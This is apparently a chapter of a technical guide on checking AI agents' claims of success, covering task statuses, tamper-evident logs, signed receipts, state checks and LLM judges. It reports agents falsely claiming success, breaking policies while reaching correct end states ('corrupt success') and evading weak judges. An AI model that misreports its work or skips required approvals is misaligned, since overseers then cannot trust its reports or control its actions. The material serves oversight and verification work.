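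In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a "completed" status is even weaker evidence that a task succeeded. Suppose a migration tool finds the disk full and returns an error. Under the earlier rule, given in the documentation for the C# version of the MCP software, that task counted as "failed". *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) explains that in the July 2026 version, the same task counts as "completed" and its result contains the error. "Failed" now covers only errors in the protocol's own message exchange. The change makes it easier to tell a broken connection from a broken task, but a coordinating agent that reads only the status will record a failed migration as complete. The agent has to open the result and check for the error flag, and even a result without one is only the tool's account of what happened.

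A2A's REJECTED state has a different weakness. It covers both an agent that can't do the task and one that won't, but a principal would want to reassign the work in the first case and perhaps redesign it in the second.

The timestamp in A2A records when the status was set, and the one in MCP records when the task was last updated. Either could be some time after anyone last looked at the database.

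Both protocols have room for a fuller report. An A2A task can carry structured data and extra labels, and an MCP result can contain whatever fields the tool's developer chooses. MCP already handles the "needs" field well. When a task is waiting for input, the server must list every outstanding request with a unique label, so the client can answer them one by one. There is no similar requirement for claims of success. In Vaswani's demonstration, a finished task returns a simulated report with the line "All stages of the pipeline completed successfully", which the client receives as ordinary text with no evidence attached.

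### Whether structure makes reports more accurate

A status field is useful only if what the agent enters depends on how the work went. Advani counted the "success" and "fail" entries that four agent designs wrote in the AppWorld tests. One wrote "success" 1,503 times and another 1,099 times, and neither ever wrote "fail". They also left 2,078 runs with no entry. An entry from either design showed that the agent had reached the end of its work, but not whether the work was right.

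Agents in the other two designs used both words, writing "success" 2,014 times and "fail" 454 times. Advani's totals imply that every "fail" was correct and that 1,425 of the "success" entries (about 71%) were false, if his tables cover the same runs. Of all the runs with an entry, 24% had succeeded, compared with 29% of those marked "success", so reading "success" raised a principal's confidence by only five percentage points. A "fail" entry was conclusive, but allowing agents to write "fail" did not get them to do so reliably. These were older models that failed most of the tasks, and a stronger agent's "success" would be better evidence.

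A badly designed form can make reports worse, as the fixed answer formats did in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Every form therefore needs a place where the agent can report an obstacle.

A good form doesn't by itself give the delegate a reason to fill it in truthfully. OpenAI has tried to provide one through training. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues had a version of GPT-5 give its normal answer and then, on request, a separate "confession" about how well it had followed its instructions, in letter and in spirit. Training rewarded the confession only for honesty, and its content did not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting that it had cut corners.

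Keeping the two rewards apart matters because the model could otherwise raise the score for its work by inflating its self-assessment. Yang and colleagues recall an earlier training project, SALMON, in which an assistant began adding statements that its answers were helpful or perfect. The researchers had to add a rule against self-praise.

Joglekar and colleagues tested the trained model in situations that can lead a model to make things up, ignore instructions, scheme or exploit flaws in a scoring system. When its main answer contained a lie or left out a shortcoming, the model often admitted this in the confession. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest, which suggests that much of their honesty came from asking for them separately. The method also assumes that admitting a fault is easier for the model than constructing a convincing cover-up, and the researchers found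 most support for this where the misbehaviour was flagrant. A confession can't reveal an error that the model hasn't noticed, so it would do little to help the agent whose new code silently discarded its own commands.

The best-known trial of structured reports between people is *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014), which studied junior doctors in nine children's hospital programmes as they handed patients over at the end of a shift. The doctors learned to report in a fixed order, called I-PASS: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor repeats the main points back so that the outgoing doctor can correct any misunderstanding before leaving.

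The researchers compared admissions before and after the change, 10,740 in all. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell by 30%. Harm that better communication could not have prevented stayed about the same, so a general improvement in patients' health is unlikely to explain the drop. Handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

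This is good evidence that a package built around a fixed form can help, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the form. The hospitals also trained the doctors, had senior staff observe them and give feedback, and ran a campaign to keep the practice going. The trial had no comparison group of hospitals working without the programme over the same period, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine sites. The doctors were also passing on information that a colleague needed, rather than claiming credit for finished work, so they had less reason to overstate anything, and the trial is weaker evidence about false claims of success than about forgotten details.

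### Box-ticking and excessive caution

Forms have a reputation for empty compliance. A delegate can write "passed" in every row without thinking, as the AppWorld agents did with "success". If the principal punishes false claims, the delegate may protect itself by attaching a warning to everything, and the principal then has to repeat checks the delegate has already done.

Whether this happens depends largely on what the principal scores. Suppose the definition of "done" has ten tests. The subagent runs them all, and nine pass. It could report the night's work in any of these ways:

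| Report | False claims | Results withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Nine passed and one failed | 0 | 0 |
| All ten passed | 1 | 0 |
| Nine passed, with no entry for the tenth | 0 | 1 |
| All ten "may need confirmation" | 0 | 10 |

A principal that counts only false claims will catch the report that all ten tests passed, but it will give the other three reports the same perfect score. Over time, the subagent would learn to say as little as possible. If the principal also counts withheld results, only the accurate report gets a perfect score. The principal can then also calculate what hedging costs. If repeating each test costs $100, the report full of warnings costs the principal $1,000 for results the subagent already had.

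Omissions are hard to count in free text because a reader can't easily tell what a paragraph should have contained. The list of tests, fixed before the work starts, shows how many results to expect. The execution record then shows which results the delegate had seen, so the principal doesn't penalise it for honestly marking a test as not run. To discourage box-ticking, the principal can treat a "passed" without evidence as an empty row.

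The scoring should give credit for partial success. Yang and colleagues argue that a useful correction to a report keeps the real progress and removes only the claims that the evidence does not support. If the principal treats nine passes and one failure as no better than ten failures, the subagent has little reason to report the one failure accurately.

Even a well-scored form covers only the problems the principal anticipated. The subagent might pass all ten tests but also notice that the old server's backups stopped running a month ago. The form should therefore end with an open field for anything unusual. Asking for this helped in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

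## Keeping records that can settle a claim

The rewritten migration report cites "Comparison log, run 3" as its evidence. If that log is missing or incomplete, or the subagent wrote it from memory, the coordinating agent again has only the subagent's word to rely on.

Yang and colleagues could not settle 56 of the 395 disputed claims they studied (14%) because the logs did not show what state the work had been in. In each case the user and the agent agreed that something was wrong, but the logs don't show exactly what. The researchers had already dropped claims whose source material was unavailable, so the unsettled share among all disputed claims is probably higher. They also could not inspect the original environment, because nobody can restore it from a transcript.

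A principal with the same gap needs a new check of the system's state, which works only until that state changes. Once customers have placed orders on the new server, comparing the two servers can no longer show directly whether the tables matched at 1:40.

### What an entry must hold

The table shows an entry for the comparison. The exit status is the number a program returns when it ends, and zero conventionally means it finished without an error.

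| Field | Entry | What it lets a reader settle |
|---|---|---|
| Task identifier | Migration 88, subagent 2 | Which job the comparison belonged to |
| Action and inputs | Row-by-row comparison, all 212 tables | Whether it covered every table |
| Target and version | Old server, and copy 3 on the new server | Whether it compared the right pair |
| Time | 1:40 | Which later changes it could not have seen |
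| Full output | One line per table, saved to a file | Which tables matched |
| Exit status | 0 | Whether the program ended with an error |

In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent uploaded a fix and told the user that it was "already on that PR", meaning a particular pull request. The target and the time settled the claim, because the pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix. An entry showing only a successful upload would have seemed to support the claim.

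A record that an agent deleted a database is of little use if it doesn't identify the database, but inputs like this are easy to leave out. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines a draft internet standard for agent identity that lists seven minimum fields for an audit record. The fields include the action the agent requested but not the inputs that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email.

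A missing identifier can also leave a claim open. In an example Zhao constructed, a company requires a person's permission for every outside email with an attachment. The agent's entry for one email refers to no permission and has no identifier linking it to other records, and the company has lost the permission server's log for that hour. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", because someone may have given permission even though the surviving records don't show it.

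*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a fuller design. It records the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran, since the two can differ. It also records any safety rules applied, any human approval, the software version, and who delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because reasoning varies between models and versions.

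### What the linter's filter removed

The "All clean" report described earlier came from an agent using Biome, a linter (a program that checks code for errors and formatting). The agent kept only the output lines that contained "Checked", which left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied."

The later check that exposed the mistake showed that Biome can print the same kind of summary alongside error messages, which the filter would have removed. The log contains everything the agent saw, but someone reading it afterwards can't tell a clean run from a failed one any more than the agent could.

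The exit status might have settled the matter, because linters normally return a non-zero number when they find errors. But when a command passes one program's output to another, most command shells report only the last program's exit status by default. If the agent filtered the output this way, the logged exit status would show only that the filter had found a matching line.

Agents have good reason to filter long output, which fills their limited working memory. The remedy is to save the full output and the linter's own exit status before showing the agent the short version. Logging whatever the command returns is not enough if the filter is inside the command. Yang and colleagues also suggest quoting the surviving line beside the claim, which would have shown the user that the line recorded only that the run had finished, not that it was free of errors.

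### Who writes the record

| Writer | What its record can show | What its record cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The delegate | What it says it did, and why | That any of it happened |
| The software that runs the delegate | The command it sent and the output it got back | Actions taken by another route, or effects that the output does not mention |
| The system acted upon | The request that arrived and the response | What the delegate meant to do, or what it did elsewhere |

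The delegate's own notes help explain its choices, but they come from the same source as the report. Records kept by the software that runs the delegate are better evidence, but they can include misleading output. If the delegate writes a comparison script that prints "all tables match" without comparing anything, the software will accurately record that output. The principal should therefore supply the test program or read the delegate's script.

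The system that the agent acts on is closest to the result. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that when an agent calls a service through a structured interface, the service can identify the caller, check the request and record it. But such a system can report its own state incorrectly, as the storage software did when it returned "success" even though the disk was full and the data was discarded.

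Zhao proves that a subagent's own log can never establish that nothing improper happened. If the log lists two table deletions, both permitted, the subagent may have made only those two, or it may have made a third without permission and left it out. The log is identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both on the claim that the subagent deleted no table without permission. "Supported" would be wrong if there was a third deletion, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

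Refuting the claim is easier, because one recorded deletion that is missing from a complete list of permissions is enough. Confirming a report of success often requires a complete log. "All checks pass" covers every check, so a log that omits a failed one can appear to support it.

It also matters who controls the logging software. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that when an organisation runs its own append-only log, outsiders still have to trust that organisation. This may be acceptable when the principal and delegate work for the same company, but less so when an outside contractor runs the agent and bills for the work.

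### A hash-chained log, step by step

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. Changing one character of the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to find different data with the same fingerprint. In a hash-chained log, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the previous entry's fingerprint. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping.

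The version in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, computes each fingerprint as:

own hash = H(previous hash, entry number, contents)

Here is a three-entry log from the migration, with invented fingerprints shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1:05, copied 212 tables | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 1:20, comparison run 2, three tables differ | 7c1e | b904 |
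| 3 | 1:40, comparison run 3, all tables match | b904 | 2fd8 |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "all tables match" to hide the earlier failure.

1. The checking program recomputes the hash of entry 1 and gets 7c1e, as recorded.
2. It recomputes the hash of entry 2. The altered text gives 51aa, but the entry still carries b904, so the program reports a break there.
3. If the forger has also replaced b904 with 51aa, entry 2 passes. Entry 3 still refers to b904, so the program reports the break at entry 3.
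4. If the forger has deleted entry 2, the entry numbers jump from 1 to 3.

A forger who recomputes every later hash leaves no break in the chain. Only someone who saved the original final hash, 2fd8, elsewhere can detect the change. The subagent should therefore send the latest hash with its report, and the coordinating agent should store it where the subagent can't alter it.

The chain can miss tampering with the last entry because no later entry refers to it. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The chain alone revealed the tampering at every position except the last. Sealing the entries in batches of 100, with a separate fingerprint for each batch, revealed it there too.

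### A signed tool receipt, step by step

A hash chain protects a log after someone has written it. A signed receipt also shows who wrote an entry. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, has the software that runs the agent issue one for every tool call. In the migration, it would work like this:

1. The subagent asks for a table comparison, and the software runs it.
2. The software writes receipt 417, with the tool's name, the time, hashes of the inputs and the full output, and the result "3 tables differ".
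3. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the subagent cannot read.
4. It stores the receipt and gives the subagent the output and the receipt number.
5. The subagent reports, "All tables match, receipt 417."
6. A checking program finds the receipt, confirms the signature and sees that three tables differ.

If the subagent had never run the comparison, it would have no genuine receipt to cite.

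In Basu's printed formula, the signature covers the receipt number, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time, but not the count of results. Someone who could edit the stored receipts could therefore change a count of 3 to 0 without invalidating the signature. A reader could catch this only by finding the full output, confirming its hash and counting again. Signing the whole receipt would avoid the problem.

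Basu's method also uses the same key to sign and to check, so anyone who can check a receipt can forge one. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes a design that suits separate organisations better. The service that receives the agent's request writes a receipt and encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it. It then signs the encrypted receipt with a private key and publishes it in a public log, and others can check the signature with the matching public key. Neither the agent nor the company running it can forge the service's signature.

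Agents can still avoid leaving a receipt by using a service that doesn't issue them. A service could also collude with the agent's operator, or the public log could return only some of the matching receipts. Figuera adds that services have little reason to take part and puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

### Measured overhead and attested execution

| Design | Time | Size | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
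| Hash-chained log with sealed batches (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | 0.048 ms per action, compared with 0.020 ms for a plain log | 512 bytes, compared with 272 | Mostly simulated actions |
| Receipts from the software running the agent (Basu) | 12 ms per response, including checks of the agent's claims | Not given | Constructed responses with planted errors |
| Receipts from the service acted upon (Figuera) | 0.45 ms to create and 0.28 ms to verify | 467 bytes | One laptop and a simulated log, with no network time |

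The times are medians, though Basu doesn't say how the 12 ms was calculated. Each row is for different work, so the fastest design can't be determined from these times. All the delays are much shorter than a database comparison that takes minutes. The slowest 1% of actions in Bindschaedler and colleagues' test took about 30 ms or more, because their system was preparing to publish a batch's fingerprint on a public blockchain. They estimate that publishing costs $2.30 per 100,000 actions on a low-fee network.

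With attested execution, a protected part of the computer's hardware would certify that an unmodified, published version of the recording software had handled the agent's calls. This would make it harder for an operator to switch the recorder off unnoticed. Bindschaedler and colleagues list attested execution as future work and do not measure its overhead.

Commercial products offer less. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic signs the reasoning Claude writes so that its servers can later confirm where the reasoning came from, but this signature is not evidence of what happened in the database afterwards. Amazon's Bedrock service keeps an audit log but does not sign each tool call.

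### An intact record of a failed task

A valid hash chain shows that nobody has altered the recorded entries since someone saved the final hash. A valid receipt shows that the holder of the key recorded a call. Neither shows that the task succeeded. If the subagent compares the wrong pair of databases, it still gets a valid receipt for that call.

The signed receipts in *Epistemic Guard* (2026) have an "executed" flag for whether the call ran and a separate "ok" flag for its outcome, two of the facts that readers might confuse. A copying tool could truthfully set both flags after copying 209 tables if nobody had told it there were 212.

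In Basu's tests, 98.7% of the claims in the most trusted group were correct. Most of the rest were wrong because the tool had returned bad data, which the receipt recorded unchanged.

Omissions are just as hard to catch. In Zhao's email example, the agent's signed log passes every integrity test but lists three emails, while the mail server shows four from the same account. Zhao also cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. A principal that can make only one improvement should usually get a second record from the system the agent acted on before adding signatures to the agent's own log.

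### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

Many companies already collect logs through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define spans for creating an agent, invoking one, running a workflow and executing a tool. In the migration, the coordinating agent's call to the subagent would be one span, and each table comparison would have its own.

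The conventions also include a conversation identifier. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, requires this identifier on every span to group the work from one session. A principal should add its own task identifier if one session covers several jobs.

OpenTelemetry labels the agent conventions "Development", and they have changed often. Greptime (2026) lists changes in each release from 1.37 to 1.41, including new conventions for the Model Context Protocol in 1.39 and a split of the agent-invocation span into two types in 1.41. OpenTelemetry has since moved the conventions to a separate repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). Logs should therefore record which version of the conventions they follow, because a search written for one release may miss entries from another.

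Standard names make logs from different agents easier to combine, but they don't guarantee that a log holds enough to settle a claim. The principal still has to confirm that its setup saves full inputs and outputs, exit statuses and the version of the target. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that ordinary monitoring systems are designed for cooperative operators and let them change the logs.

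Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, but, as Zhao observes, it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. The requirement takes effect in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others.

### Storage, privacy and reading time

Bindschaedler and colleagues' entries are 512 bytes each, so 100,000 of them take up about 51 megabytes. Full outputs can be far larger. A principal could save space by keeping only their hashes, but a hash is only useful for confirming that an output is the original. If nobody kept the output, nobody can use the hash to find out which tables differed. The coordinating agent should therefore keep the full comparison at least until it no longer needs the old database as a fallback and the time for disputes has passed.

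Complete logs can also expose customers' names, passwords and private messages. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) calls for restricting access to the data, collecting only what is necessary and limiting how long it is kept. The people who published the coding sessions that Yang and colleagues studied used one program to remove personal details and another to remove passwords and other credentials.

Removing data from a hash-chained log would normally break the chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the sensitive data, storing it separately, and computing each entry's hash from a fingerprint of that data. It can then erase the data after a set period without breaking the chain. Readers can still confirm that the comparison took place and what outcome the log recorded, but they can no longer check that outcome against the output.

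Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry's contents with a different key, so an auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand can receive the keys to those three entries without being able to read the rest.

Someone also has to find the relevant entry. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain log for a particular safety check and got 79 matches, only one of which was right. A search on labelled fields returned only the right one. The researchers designed both the incident and the searches, so the advantage of labelled fields may be smaller in practice. Programs can do some of this reading, but a person may still need to judge the result. The subagent can spare that person most of the search by giving an entry number for each claim. The person can then check "all tables match" against one logged comparison instead of looking through a night's worth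 of commands.

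## Checking a report against the records and the system

Suppose the coordinating agent approves the subagent's request to pause ordering. At 2:20 the subagent reports, "Migration complete. All 212 tables match, customers can log in and place orders, and invoice totals agree. Three tables differed earlier because of a network timeout. I changed nothing on the old server." Ordering stays paused while the coordinating agent decides whether to switch customers over.

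It can check the report in five steps:

1. Split the report into claims that it can test separately.
2. Pick out the claims on which the decision depends.
3. Read the environment state directly for each of those claims.
4. Confirm that each reading concerns the right target and version, under the right conditions.
5. Use the execution record for whatever the state cannot show.

### The five steps in the migration

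The report makes six claims besides "migration complete", which only sums them up.

| Claim | Does the switch depend on it? | How the coordinating agent checks it |
|---|---|---|
| All 212 tables match | Yes | Compares the two databases with its own program |
| Customers can log in | Yes | Logs in with a test account |
| Customers can place orders | Yes | Places a test order and finds it in the new database |
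| Invoice totals agree | Yes | Runs the invoices on both servers |
| A timeout caused the earlier differences | No | Leaves the question for the morning |
| The subagent changed nothing on the old server | Yes | Reads the old server's own log of changes |

The coordinating agent identifies the claims that matter by asking whether it would still switch if a given claim were false. Its decision depends on whether the tables match now, though an engineer may also want to know what caused the earlier differences. Yang and colleagues give reviewers much the same advice.

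For the third step, the coordinating agent uses its own account and its own test program, because asking the subagent "Are you sure?" would only produce another report. Zhu and Cai similarly argue that verifying AI systems in general requires comparing the observed state with the objective rather than relying on the model's belief that it succeeded.

The fourth step is separate because the test order might go through but land in the old database if the shop's website still connects there. The coordinating agent therefore has to look for the order in the new database. It should also confirm that ordering was still paused when it compared the tables. Even then, a test with one account at two in the morning gives little evidence of how the system will perform on a busy afternoon.

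Checking the claim about the old server requires the fifth step. If the subagent had deleted forty orders from the old server before copying it, the two databases would still match. The old server's change log or a backup from before the job began could reveal the deletion.

### The valve light and the login link

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure, as it should have, but then failed to close. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a control room light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed and disregarded other signs, and the reactor lost coolant for more than two hours. The Commission also found that the light had been added after an incident a year earlier in which the valve had stuck open.

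Software has many such lights, including the "completed" statuses described earlier. The question to ask of any indicator is which event switches it on.

The operators also misjudged how much water was in the cooling system because they relied on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the system's pressure. They were used to keeping that level at a set point. Fearing that the whole system was filling with water, they cut the emergency supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core then went without water for long periods. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the supply alone. A row count is a similarly indirect measure of a database's contents, because two tables can have the same number of rows but different data.

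A browser agent built on the model Llama 3.3 70B logged itself out of a practice website and then reported a successful login. It had entered a username and password, clicked the login button and seen a "Logout" link, which it correctly took as a sign that it had logged in. It then clicked that link. The page now showed a "Login" link, and the agent reported, "Login link is present, indicating a successful login." It reported a false success in 34 of 89 attempts at this task. An agent built on another model, Mistral Small, stopped when it saw the "Logout" link.

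The Llama agent looked at the real page and described it accurately, but drew the wrong conclusion from it. A program caught the error because someone had chosen the test before the run (the final page must show "Logout") and had kept it from the agent. A check one click earlier would have passed, so the principal should check the state after the delegate's last action.

A check can also be written so that it always passes. One script for analysing these login runs looked for the telltale extra click only in failed runs, so it could only report a perfect match. To test its own comparison program, the coordinating agent can delete a row from a spare copy of the database and confirm that the program reports a difference.

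### What a correct end state can hide

A state check covers only the part of the system it reads. The subagent may have switched off a firewall to speed up the copying, or left a file of customer addresses in a shared folder, and the tables would still match. To look for such side effects, the coordinating agent can list every action in the record that changed something and cross off the ones the job required, which leaves the actions that need an explanation.

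In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) used a program to do this for simulated customer-service tasks, to check an AI judge, GPT-5. The judge had reported 171 forbidden or harmful actions, and in 155 of those cases the agent had done something the task did not call for. Strict comparisons also produce false alarms. Some of the test's database comparisons failed an agent for any unexpected change, even when it had found a legitimate alternative.

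An agent can also reach the right end state by breaking the rules, which Cao and colleagues call "corrupt success". In their tests, three agents handled retail and airline requests under written policies on matters such as refunds and who must authorise a change. GPT-5 then graded each run using the policy, the correct answer and the full transcript. It checked whether the agent had followed the policy, described it accurately, done what it claimed to have done, reported prices and other data correctly, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. A successful run counted as corrupt if it failed any of these checks.

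| Agent and domain | Successful runs | Successful with no violation | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

A principal choosing between the last two models for retail work would prefer Mistral on end states alone and Kimi once violations count.

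"Corrupt" is a broad label here that includes misquoting a price or leaving a question unanswered. Disallowed actions made up 35% of GPT-5's violations in the airline domain, 30% of Kimi's and 24% of Mistral's. The researchers read all 131 corrupt airline cases and confirmed about 94% of them. Some of the judge's mistakes were over minor wording differences, such as "forfeited" for "non-refundable". The method also treats every violation as equally serious.

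Even so, the result limits what a principal can learn from a state check. A subagent that skips a required approval but copies the database correctly will pass every test of the new server. If the principal then gives the subagent a harder job because those tests passed, the subagent may skip an approval that would have prevented a loss.

Other goals, such as tidy customer notes, can't be confirmed by reading the system's state. The coordinating agent can still test the parts with definite answers, such as whether every phone number is still there. Whoever approves a sample of the notes should choose it at random and read it before seeing the subagent's description. Cao and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their method, which cannot detect breaches of unwritten expert norms.

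### Tracing a claim to the action behind it

When the system's current state can't confirm or refute a claim, the reader has to find the action that would support it. It is best to work out what the record would contain if the claim were true before opening the log, because someone who reads a long list of successful commands from the top can easily overlook a missing action.

The table applies this to four reports that Yang and colleagues examined.

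| Claim | What would support it | What the record contained |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had added a pop-up hint in seven places | Seven edits, each displaying the hint | For one button, only a line making the hint available for use |
| "All changes are in place" on a page that needed a drop-down list of domains | An edit to every control where users enter a domain | An edit to one form and a successful build, with the page's other controls unchanged |
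| "All tasks complete" on a job to give new, rebuilt and recovered tables the same indexes | A test on each kind of table, including tables already in the new format | Two passing tests, and code that stopped early for tables already in the new format |
| A particular audio component was causing the silence | A test that isolated the component | A delegated assessment that it might be the cause |

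The claim about the indexes is the hardest to catch, because both tests were relevant and passed. The reader would have to ask which tables the tests left out.

After finding the action, the reader compares its target, version and conditions with the claim and reads its full output. The reader should then read to the end of the record in case a later action undid the result. In the login example, a click logged the agent in, but the next line of the record shows that the login didn't last.

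Claims about causes need a different kind of support. They need an observation that would have come out differently if the explanation were wrong. When a "Fractor is done!" message was missing, one agent said the program didn't print it during a dry run, which is a trial that changes nothing. The user then showed the output of a dry run that included the message, which disproved that explanation but left the missing message unexplained. A fix that works is weaker evidence for an explanation than it seems, because it may have removed several harmless things along with the actual fault.

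If the reader finds no action that supports the claim, it may still be true, so the next step is to look for contrary evidence or check the system's current state.

### Automating the comparison with FaithDetector

Tracing every claim by hand takes time, so Yang and colleagues built a program called FaithDetector to do it. It gives the full report and the record of the work before it to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. Guided by the team's categories of false claim, the model picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the record, and labels it faithful or unfaithful, with evidence and reasons. The model isn't given anything that happened after the report, such as a complaint from the user.

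The researchers compared it with a simpler baseline, in which they gave the same model the same material and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports that people had already labelled.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of unfaithful claims that it flagged | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision: share of its flags that were right | 90.93% | 78.75% |
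| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Unfaithful claims missed, out of about 484 | about 63 | about 195 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of about 1,872 | about 42 | about 78 |

The published rates imply the counts in the last two rows. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both precision and recall are high. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for unfaithful claims and the F1 for faithful ones. FaithDetector's F1 was 88.91% for unfaithful claims and 97.21% for faithful ones.

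Of the claims that FaithDetector let through, 3.3% were unfaithful, compared with 9.8% for the baseline. One report described a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but the code loaded them only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught the difference and the baseline did not.

FaithDetector can also be too strict. One agent reported that an installation command had generated a certain file. The researchers accepted the claim because the file had been absent before, the command succeeded, and the command normally creates that file. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. A principal with access to the folder can quickly settle such a dispute by checking for the file.

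The comparison favours FaithDetector because the researchers who devised its categories also labelled the claims, and they acknowledge that their labels may share the detector's errors. FaithDetector depends on the record, so a report that repeats an error in the record will look faithful.

### Why language-model judges missed false successes

Many companies have a language model read an agent's work and judge whether it succeeded. In Advani's tests, such judges were bad at detecting false successes.

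He measured them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting half. Say two false successes score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The false success scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and scoring every false success above every true one gives 1.

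Advani tried five judges with five different prompts on tau2-bench, the customer-service test described earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 0.640, and the best results of the other four ranged from 0.538 to 0.573. He also gave three of the judges the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, and Sonnet then reached 0.632.

Advani's explanation is that the judges relied on confident language. For the three judges he analysed, average suspicion scores were 0.27 to 0.36 lower for runs whose closing message claimed success than for runs whose message admitted failure, whatever the actual outcome. He also had the judges score false successes against honest failures. Both groups had failed, so a judge that considered only outcomes would have rated them about equally, giving an AUROC near 0.5. The actual values were between 0.18 and 0.30, meaning the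 judges rated the honest failure as more likely to have failed in 70% to 82% of pairs.

Confident closing messages can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet's score rose only from 0.576 to 0.640 when Advani removed them. The judges apparently also had trouble telling from the remaining conversation and tool results whether the task had succeeded.

Simple text classifiers did better. They count the words and word pairs in a run, give rarer ones more weight, and learn from labelled examples which ones tend to accompany false success. They scored 0.825 and 0.849 on tasks absent from their training data. Advani had identified the false successes partly by phrases such as "has been processed", so a classifier might have learned only his selection rule. To test this, he retrained one without the closing messages, and its score on a random split of the data fell only from 0.934 to 0.924.

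Training on thousands of labelled runs from the same test gave the classifiers an advantage over the judges. When Advani trained them on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse, they scored only 0.66 to 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought one of them back up to 0.83. A principal that wants to use such a classifier therefore needs a set of its own reports that it has already checked for accuracy.

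Advani repeated the comparison on AppWorld, where the judges scored at most 0.54 and a classifier scored 0.95. This result is less informative than it seems, because the AppWorld data contained only false successes and honest failures. Advani had asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored about 0.5. The classifier had learned to tell runs that the agent had marked "success" from runs it had marked "fail", which requires only reading the mark.

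### Newer judges

Advani's judges date from 2024 and 2025. In the most recent test of a judge, the baseline in Yang and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Astra found about 60% of unfaithful claims when simply asked to look for them, which is well above guessing. With FaithDetector's instructions, the same model found 87%. How the principal sets up the judge evidently matters a great deal, though the study does not isolate which part helped.

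Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, also found that instructions matter. They replaced one general judge with several narrow ones, each checking one aspect of an agent's work, such as whether it followed its plan or called its tools correctly. All the judges used Claude Sonnet 4. On records of agents doing web research, the narrow judges together found 267 of the 281 errors that people had marked (95.0%), while the general judge found 154 (54.8%). These figures don't count false alarms, which several judges may raise more often than one. The test also covered every kind of error in the record, many of which may never have reached the final report.

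Xu and colleagues obtained much better scores from judges than Advani did. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored between 0.825 and 0.844 on the runs of three different agents. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scored about 0.8 on the same runs, so newer technology is probably not the main reason for the difference. Their test was easier in two ways. The agents had met obvious obstacles, such as missing files, that appeared in the record. The faithful reports also included admissions of failure, which a judge can recognise from the wording alone. In Advani's main test, the judge had to tell false success from real success.

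Cao and colleagues' judge was right about 94% of the time when it reported a corrupt success. The researchers reviewed only the cases it flagged, so this figure doesn't show how many violations it missed.

None of these studies repeats Advani's test with current models, so his ceiling of 0.65 may no longer hold. The studies do support giving a judge the execution record, asking it narrow questions, and making it cite the entry behind each verdict so someone can look it up.

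### Signals inside the model

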